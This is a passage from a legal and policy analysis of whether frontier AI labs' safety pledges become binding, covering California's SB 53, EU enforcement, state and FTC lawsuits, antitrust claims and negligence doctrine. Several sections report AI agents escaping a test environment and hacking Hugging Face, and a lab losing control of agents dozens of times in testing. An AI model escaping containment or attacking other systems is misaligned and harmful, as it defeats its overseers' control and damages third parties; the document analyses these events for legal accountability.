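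The Midas Project answered that OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. It found the company's conclusion harder to accept because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks by itself. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the documents were unambiguous.

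The timing seems to be the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the same document it used to show compliance, so nobody outside the company could have relied on that reading beforehand. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to amend the framework openly, which would have left little to argue about. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, keep it up to date and be honest about it.

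OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and it defended its conduct by interpreting the text rather than by claiming it was free to ignore its framework. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated this kind of defence as support for a rule. Here, though, a statute already made the framework binding, which is enough to explain why OpenAI argued that way.

### What has happened since

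The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nobody has published an official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex, so the ambiguity remains.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with the law. The company promised in it to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three further violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

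OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. Unless the system cards contain something that counts as a summary of the results, OpenAI seems either to have broken its own framework by never assigning the tiers, or to have assigned them without publishing the required summary.

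No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. But the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

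*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had already said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore hack one company for two and a half days, as OpenAI's did, without their developer having to report it under SB 53.

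OpenAI, which did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill, said the governor should have accepted the stricter one. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in early December Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and set "speed limits". PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want to station independent auditors inside the companies. If they succeed, California would require labs to have outside evaluators instead of only requiring them to describe how they use them.

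European enforcement has also just begun. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

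On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the European law has a gap much like California's, because legislators in both places were thinking mainly about released models.

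### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that requires companies to follow their own safety policies is harder on those whose policies are precise. Anyone could check xAI's limit on how often its models lied, but a company that promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" can hardly be shown to have broken that promise. In its February dispute, OpenAI could defend itself by citing the ambiguous wording about autonomy, but in the September dispute its critics could check its conduct against the four categories and three tiers.

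A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a lab to promise less, or to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does. But the separate policy might also be binding. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls it, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition. A court might rule that the label makes no difference, or it might let a company choose which document is binding.

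California's law sets some limits on vagueness. A company can be fined for failing to publish a compliant framework, and a framework that names no thresholds and describes no safeguards would probably not comply. The Attorney General could argue that a sufficiently empty framework doesn't "describe" anything. But nobody has tested how much detail is enough, and Ziosi lists this among the choices California still has to make. Vagueness is less of a problem in Europe because the Act itself requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, even if their frameworks are vague.

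It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has already made labs more guarded. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and it had weakened parts of the policy before any such law existed.

### Federal measures

The federal government has mostly tried to stop state rules from spreading. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which future models with major security implications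 would have to be "proven safe" before release.

The order President Trump issued in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), access can begin up to 30 days beforehand, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

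Ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive, using a power unrelated to any pledge. The directive barred people who were not American citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. CSIS observed that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold Mythos back in April. By June the government had found a way to restrict it, at least for foreigners, under rules meant for sensitive technology. Lawfare calls the combined result a licensing system in practice. It lets the government stop a release but gives labs little guidance on when to hold one back themselves.

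Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would adopt the main elements of the state laws and override state laws on AI development for three years. On 29 September, six company leaders signed the White House Accord, promising internal and external checks. The same day, opponents blocked a federal bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory, so the government had no statute to enforce the companies' promise.

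SB 53 gives way to conflicting federal law under its own terms. If Congress overrode the state laws without an equivalent replacement, California's labs would no longer be legally required to follow their frameworks.

### Did the statutes record a duty or create one?

The International Law Commission described three ways a treaty can relate to custom. The treaty may declare a rule that already exists. It may crystallise a rule that was still forming, with the negotiations and the text completing the process. Or it may generate a new rule, if states later follow its provision as a matter of general law. Lawyers can ask similar questions about how a Californian statute relates to the labs' earlier practice, although a statute is not a treaty.

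SB 53 does not fit well with the idea that legislators merely recorded an existing duty. In the act's findings, they described the labs' practice as voluntary, and nothing there suggests that labs already had to publish or follow a framework. They also stated that the act's duties add to any under other laws, so they did not deny that labs might owe something else to the public.

A better argument is that SB 53 completed, or crystallised, a rule that was still forming, and this argument is strongest for the publication of safety frameworks. The leading American labs had all published frameworks, the legislature noted this, and New York, Illinois and the EU soon adopted similar requirements. The same argument failed in the North Sea cases, partly because the equidistance provision had begun as something of an experiment. SB 53 is also openly experimental. The state must reconsider the main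 definitions every year, and CSIS describes the states as test beds. Crystallisation would also require the labs to increasingly believe that they were legally bound, but Anthropic wanted a statute precisely because companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures.

The most convincing explanation for the duty to *follow* a framework is that legislators created it because no such duty existed. Before 2026, a lab could publish a framework and depart from it without breaking any rule specific to frameworks, although it might have misled someone. SB 53 changed that, and OpenAI's confident statements about compliance came afterwards.

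The failed bills are only limited evidence against a duty to stop. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, not because he thought labs should be free to release dangerous models. Legislators can also reject a provision because it is badly drafted or because they fear losing an industry. Still, New York's legislators would have had less reason to delete the sentence requiring labs to hold back a model that was too dangerous if they had believed labs were already obliged to do so.

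The statutes might help create a rule of customary international law, because legislation counts directly as state practice. California's legislation counts too, since the Commission treats a territorial unit's conduct as that of the whole state. But California, New York and Illinois all belong to one state for this purpose, the United States, whose federal government has set up a task force to challenge such laws. The Commission says that a state's practice may carry less weight when its organs disagree. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU legally required evaluations.

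Similar laws in many more countries could create customary international law only if those countries passed them in the belief that international law required it. California's legislators justified SB 53 by the need to inform the public and the government, and did not mention any international duty. European officials who investigate Anthropic or OpenAI will likewise rely on the AI Act rather than an international duty. A large fine would make labs take the Act more seriously, but it would be evidence of custom only if the Commission, or the governments behind it, claimed that labs anywhere in the world had to behave as the Act requires.

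## How have the pledges been used in lawsuits and investigations?

People suing or investigating the labs have mostly used the labs' safety promises as evidence that a company misled the public or knew about a danger. Few have argued that the promises themselves were binding. Most of the 2026 cases rely on consumer protection and nuisance laws that are much older than frontier AI, and no court appears to have decided yet whether a lab broke the law by departing from a safety pledge.

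### How a broken promise becomes deception

American law can penalise a company for breaking a public promise even though the promise itself isn't law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar statutes. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy statement, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

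Suppose a lab's website says that outside experts test every model before release, and a hospital chooses that lab over a rival partly for this reason. The lab then releases a model that no outsider has tested, but leaves the statement up. Deception law only required the lab to avoid telling customers something false that might influence their choice, so the lab could have complied by either arranging the tests or deleting the statement.

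A company can therefore avoid some deception claims by changing a pledge before breaking it. Customers who sign up after the change have no false statement to complain about. Anthropic published its February 2026 rollback and gave its reasons, so it would be hard to attack as deception, at least on behalf of anyone who became a customer afterwards.

Changing a promise does not always free a company from it. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then changed its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair, and Gateway settled. A customer who had paid a lab for a year's access because of a safety promise might make a similar argument if the lab dropped the promise after a month.

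Small print also doesn't always protect companies. In 2009 the FTC accused Sears of deceiving people who installed its tracking software, because Sears only disclosed how much the software recorded deep inside a long licence agreement. A regulator could similarly argue that Anthropic's prominent promise to pause was misleading because the 2024 escape clause was in a footnote, although the full policy was public.

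Vague promises are legally safer for companies because courts usually treat a claim that nobody can check, such as a general commitment to safety, as "puffery" that no reasonable customer would rely on. Among the labs' pledges, the clearest candidate for a deception case is probably xAI's numerical limit on how often its models may lie, which its coding model exceeded. Even if the limit applied to that model, a regulator would have to show that customers were likely to care.

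### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman personally of deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, negligence and gross negligence, and asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. Most of the allegations concern harm linked to ChatGPT, including suicides, shootings and children's dependence on the chatbot. But the state also uses OpenAI's promises about severe risks in several ways.

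One of these was a promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on how to control AI that might turn against people. Relying on a *New Yorker* investigation, Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. But OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, not in 2022 as Florida alleges, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. A small share of a later, much larger total might have been consistent with that promise.

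Florida also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in one paragraph of its factual allegations. It alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's 2024 launch to beat Google by a day, and replaced months of safety testing with one week. According to the state, the framework required extensive evaluation by highly qualified staff and outside auditors for high-risk systems. Florida uses this to support its claim that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Under this theory, breaking the framework is not a separate violation. OpenAI might reply that it had rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so the requirements for high-risk systems did not apply.

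The Florida Attorney General quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to prove that the company knew about the dangers. In the report, OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes if it received unsafe input. Knowledge also affects the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

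This is awkward for the promise to publish test results, because Florida would have had less evidence if OpenAI had reported less. But OpenAI can cite the same report to show that it didn't hide the problem. Florida will probably answer that few ChatGPT users read technical reports, and it alleges that the company's advertisements don't mention that the chatbot makes mistakes.

Florida comes closest to treating a promise as a source of duty. In its negligence claim, it alleges that OpenAI's duties "were assumed voluntarily, as a condition for the privilege of selling" ChatGPT in the state. But as worded, those duties come from selling the product, and nothing in the claim ties them to the framework or any other pledge.

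Even if Florida won its lawsuit completely, OpenAI might not have to keep its safety promises. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the orders Florida wants. One would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI could comply either by making the product safer or by making more modest claims about it.

### The eight states and California

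Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built stronger protections for young people than many other AI products have.

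These suits are mainly about product safety rather than safety frameworks. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of violating their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* likewise focuses on what people were led to believe about ChatGPT's safety. The statements at issue are assurances to users, which fit deception law more naturally than a policy on biological weapons does.

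Two features bring the suits closer to the labs' pledges. The allegations extend to AI agents that hack into computer systems, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arkansas is also seeking a pause on testing advanced models, in addition to $10,000 per violation, as Stan (2026) reported in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. If a court ordered the pause, OpenAI would have to stop that testing whether or not its own framework required it to.

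California's suit of 16 November is more directly about how a frontier lab handles dangerous models. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its nuisance law. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It calls these statements misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

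California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state uses this allegation to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading, much as Florida uses the Preparedness Framework. California separately argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The state has information that outsiders lacked. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

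Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet tested the state's accusation. Some of the underlying facts are undisputed, since OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents hacked Hugging Face. The dispute is about whether the company misled people beforehand and whether its precautions were unlawfully weak.

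### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

On 12 November, four days before California sued, the non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a case in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and reports that the groups want to block the companies' development of AI models.

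The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as California, but in its opening pages, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' warnings rather than their safety frameworks. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%. Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity.

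The groups use these statements as proof that the companies know the risks they are taking. They also cite a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups were using the warning in court within two days.

Executives who openly predict disaster are hard to accuse of hiding the danger, so Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies need to show that developing AI systems that could cause disaster is unfair or unlawful even if the developers are honest about the risk. They allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their models. If these allegations are true, the companies' safety frameworks are inadequate, but the companies may still have kept the promises in those frameworks.

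Unlike California, the non-profits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. They may be able to do so, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation may sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time and resources to fight a threat to its mission. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt work on a technology that legislators have so far chosen to regulate mainly through disclosure.

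### What the investigators are looking for

Investigators can compare a company's public promises with its private records, which outsiders usually can't do. In June, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. It covered advertising, user engagement, health data and internal company policies, according to a source in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). With internal documents, investigators could settle questions that can't be answered from published frameworks, such as how well a lab protects its model weights.

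After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws. The coalition asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. It also told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". This demand closely resembles the promise to stop if a risk cannot be controlled. But the attorneys general based it on existing statutes, and their letter doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any of them.

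The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

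The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law in these investigations. If it does, it could allege deception, which requires a misleading statement, or unfairness, which requires a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The choice would matter for the pledges because an unfairness claim doesn't depend on a misleading statement, so a lab couldn't escape one by withdrawing a statement or rewriting its framework.

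| Case | Legal theory | Promise or statement cited | What it is cited for | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, nuisance | Computing promise, Preparedness Framework, GPT-4 report | Misleading the public; knowledge of the risk; background | Complaint filed 1 June 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Consumer protection | Assurances that ChatGPT is safe | Misleading the public | Complaints filed 14 October 2026 |
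| Irreplaceable v. Anthropic and others | Unfair competition | Executives' warnings, Anthropic's prospectus | Knowledge of the risk | Complaint filed 12 November 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, nuisance | Assurances about monitoring and secure testing; internal policies | Misleading the public; knowledge of the risk | Complaint filed 16 November 2026 |
| FTC investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | Documents on incidents and safeguards | Not yet clear | Investigation |

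Florida uses its computing allegation partly as background, to portray OpenAI as a company that put revenue before safety. Its references to OpenAI's founding promise to benefit humanity without needing to make a profit serve the same purpose. That promise was also part of the background to Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit, which went to trial in 2026. Such promises help support arguments about motive, but they are of little use in deciding whether companies must test models or publish the results.

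An ordinary advertising case has gone further in court than the safety claims. Subscribers accused Anthropic of exaggerating how much use they would get from its expensive Claude plans, and the company answered that it had never promised fixed amounts (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). A federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading" (Law360, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). The judge did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone. But the subscribers had paid for a specific benefit and could say what they had lost, which few people could do if a lab broke a promise to pause.

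### How privacy promises became rules

Repeated deception cases can eventually produce rules that apply even to companies that made no promises, as happened with privacy. In the late 1990s, the United States had no general privacy statute for businesses, and many websites posted privacy policies voluntarily. The FTC began to treat departures from those policies as deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, it accused GeoCities, a host of personal websites, of misleading members about how the company used their information.

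The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these cases had become "functionally equivalent" to common law. Nearly all had ended in settlements, which do not formally bind other companies. But privacy lawyers studied each settlement to learn what the FTC would accept, and advised clients accordingly.

The FTC's data-security cases gradually depended less on exact promises. In 2002 the FTC settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who received messages through its Prozac website. The FTC reasoned that a company that promises confidentiality implies that it takes reasonable steps to protect it. In 2005, without relying on any promise, the FTC accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of an unfair practice for poorly protecting customers' card details. In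 a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court agreed that the FTC could treat weak data security as an unfair practice.

A settlement can also keep a company from abandoning a pledge. The FTC usually settles through orders that last twenty years. It generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 order.

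Suppose the FTC accused a lab of misleading customers about its safety tests, and the lab settled by agreeing to have outsiders test every major model for twenty years. The lab's board could no longer vote to drop that commitment. If several labs accepted similar orders, others would probably adopt the same practice to avoid an investigation. The FTC might eventually argue that selling a frontier model without such tests is unfair, whatever the company has promised.

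Much of what made this possible for privacy also exists for AI. The labs have published detailed policies, there is no comprehensive federal statute, and the FTC and the states are already investigating. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, so a company can't avoid making promises by staying silent. The state's SB 53 does much the same for AI safety frameworks.

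Most obviously, there has been no settlement. The FTC would also have trouble fitting severe risks into consumer protection law. A privacy policy protects the people who give a website their email addresses, and they can choose another website if the policy is bad. A safety framework is largely meant to protect people who may never use the lab's products. For example, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, but not because Hugging Face had believed what OpenAI told its customers.

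Unfairness is a better fit because it doesn't depend on what anybody read. But the FTC would still need evidence of a likely injury to consumers, which is easier to provide for stolen card details than for a catastrophe that has never happened. The hacks of 2026 give the FTC more concrete evidence. There are also far fewer frontier labs than websites, and the labs' frameworks differ widely, so cases may be too rare to produce detailed rules.

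Courts might also resist vague orders. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to keep a reasonable data security programme, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. An order to keep "catastrophic risk acceptably low" would be open to the same objection. An order that required a named test before each release would be easier to defend, but might soon become outdated.

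Large state settlements could have an effect similar to that of FTC orders. Eight states sued OpenAI after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Other companies are likely to pay attention to a settlement that large, even if no judge has ruled on the merits. Any rules that grew out of such cases would still be American domestic law, not international custom.

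### Can agreeing to be careful be illegal?

Plaintiffs have accused the labs of illegally agreeing to slow down, as well as of moving too fast. On 18 September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse the companies of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". On this theory, the companies' shared support for slower development is evidence of a conspiracy against their customers.

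American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't ban companies from making the same decision separately. Airlines may match each other's fares, for example, as long as they don't agree to do so. The plaintiffs therefore need more evidence than similar statements by several chief executives. The law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation, even if the legislation would reduce competition. Labs therefore face much less legal risk if they ask Congress to slow everyone down than if they agree among themselves to slow down.

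If the users did prove an agreement, the labs could not count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it says that a race between labs makes everyone less safe.

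The antitrust risk differs between the six candidate rules. Agreements on how to report test results or protect model weights do little to reduce what customers can buy, and might even help them compare products. An agreement to withhold models or stop training them directly restricts supply. Antitrust law is therefore most likely to discourage labs from adopting a common practice of withholding models or stopping training, for which they already have the weakest record.

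Antitrust risk also complicates the search for a sense of obligation. Evidence that the labs accept a shared duty to pause would include statements that all of them are bound to do it and criticism of any lab that doesn't. An antitrust plaintiff would look for the same statements as proof of an agreement, so a careful lawyer would advise each lab to describe its pauses as its own independent choice. When Amodei called Anthropic's restrictions in November "voluntary and unilateral", he may simply have been describing them accurately, but he also had a legal reason to choose those words. That makes his words somewhat weaker evidence that the labs feel no obligation to one another.

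It is less clear how much the antitrust risk has changed what labs do. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which suggests he saw antitrust law as a real obstacle. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Eleven days after the suit, the leaders of all four companies or their AI businesses signed the White House Accord. The suit therefore did not stop them from making joint promises, though none of those was a promise to slow down.

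In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure labs that want to share information about dangerous incidents or agree on testing methods. It would probably reassure them less about a joint pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute requiring every lab to stop at the same threshold would avoid this problem, since companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.

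## Could common safety practice set the standard of care in negligence?

Common safety practice could help set the standard of care for frontier labs, but would not settle it. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires, measured by what a reasonable person or firm would have done. American courts look at what others in the same business do to work that out. They don't ask whether those others thought the law required it, so it matters much less here than in customary international law that the labs call their promises voluntary.

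Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that they suffered a kind of damage the law compensates. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract, so negligence can protect strangers whom a trade usage would leave out.

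### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the tugs' crews didn't hear them because the only receivers on board, which were the crews' own, weren't working.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with radio receivers. A decent receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. The trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand thought this went too far, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews to provide them. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. He added that some precautions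 are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

The modern version of the rule is in section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute. Following a custom is evidence that a defendant was careful, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence that it was careless, but neither is conclusive. According to a comment quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, following custom "confirms that the actor has behaved in an ordinary way", but ordinary behaviour can still be negligent.

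The practice doesn't have to be universal. New York's highest court held in 1982 that a tenant injured by a glass shower door could rely on evidence that landlords commonly used safety glass. A widespread practice shows that a precaution is feasible and that people in the business know about the danger, so departing from it looks bad to a jury.

There is good reason not to let an industry's customs determine the standard of care. Bederman (2012), in *Torts*, observes that the wrongdoer and the victim usually don't belong to a shared community. Someone injured by an AI model has never agreed to the level of caution that labs find convenient. Medicine has traditionally been an exception, because doctors' own customs set the standard. But UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that the American Law Institute moved away from this rule in 2024, so that custom now informs its standard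 for doctors without determining it. Some scholars have proposed treating AI developers as professionals too. If courts did so under the older medical rule, labs would largely set their own standard.

Published standards can also differ from actual practice. A 2017 Iowa case, available on Justia, concerned a baseball player hit by a ball in a school dugout. The player's expert cited a private standards body that recommended fencing across the whole opening of certain dugouts. The trial judge didn't let the school show what other schools' dugouts looked like, and the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial partly for that reason. In a case against a lab, the injured person would probably cite the EU's Code of Practice or METR's work on safety frameworks, and the lab would reply with evidence of what its rivals do.

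### When a promise creates a duty

American law generally doesn't oblige people to protect strangers from dangers they didn't create. But someone who undertakes to protect others may have to do it carefully. Under the Restatement, this duty arises if a person undertakes a service that they know, or should know, reduces the risk of physical harm to others. Usually, either the person's carelessness must also make the risk greater than it would have been without the undertaking, or somebody must rely on the undertaking.

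In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart*, a federal case from 1930, a railway company had kept a watchman at a level crossing although no statute required one. The watchman gave no warning, and a train hit a truck. A passenger in the truck knew about the watchman and had taken the lack of a warning to mean it was safe to cross. The court held the company liable because it had led people to rely on a precaution and then failed to provide it.

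A lab's framework fits this doctrine less well. If a lab promises a test and skips it, the model is no more dangerous than if the lab had promised nothing. The injured person therefore needs to show reliance, and most people have never read a safety framework. A company that builds products on the model could show reliance more easily, because it might skip its own tests after reading that the lab had done them. The Restatement lets an injured third party invoke someone else's reliance, so that company's customers or neighbours might have a claim against the lab.

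Courts might also doubt that publishing a policy counts as providing a service to anyone. Even if it does, a lab can generally end an undertaking by giving fair warning, as Anthropic arguably did when it published its February 2026 rollback.

A lab usually doesn't have to make a promise to owe a duty of care, because it creates the risk itself by releasing a model. A promise matters most where a court is reluctant to find a duty, for instance because a criminal directly caused the harm.

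### A skipped test

Suppose five of the six leading labs test whether each new model can break into industrial control systems. If a model can, they block requests to do so before releasing it. The sixth lab skips the test and has no safety framework. A criminal uses its new model to shut down the refrigeration in a warehouse, and $3 million worth of medicine spoils. The warehouse company, which has never used the model, sues the lab.

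The lab would probably first argue that it owed no duty to prevent someone else's crime. Courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies and researchers have publicly warned about serious misuse, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable. The five rivals' tests would be further evidence that it was foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and might do the same for labs.

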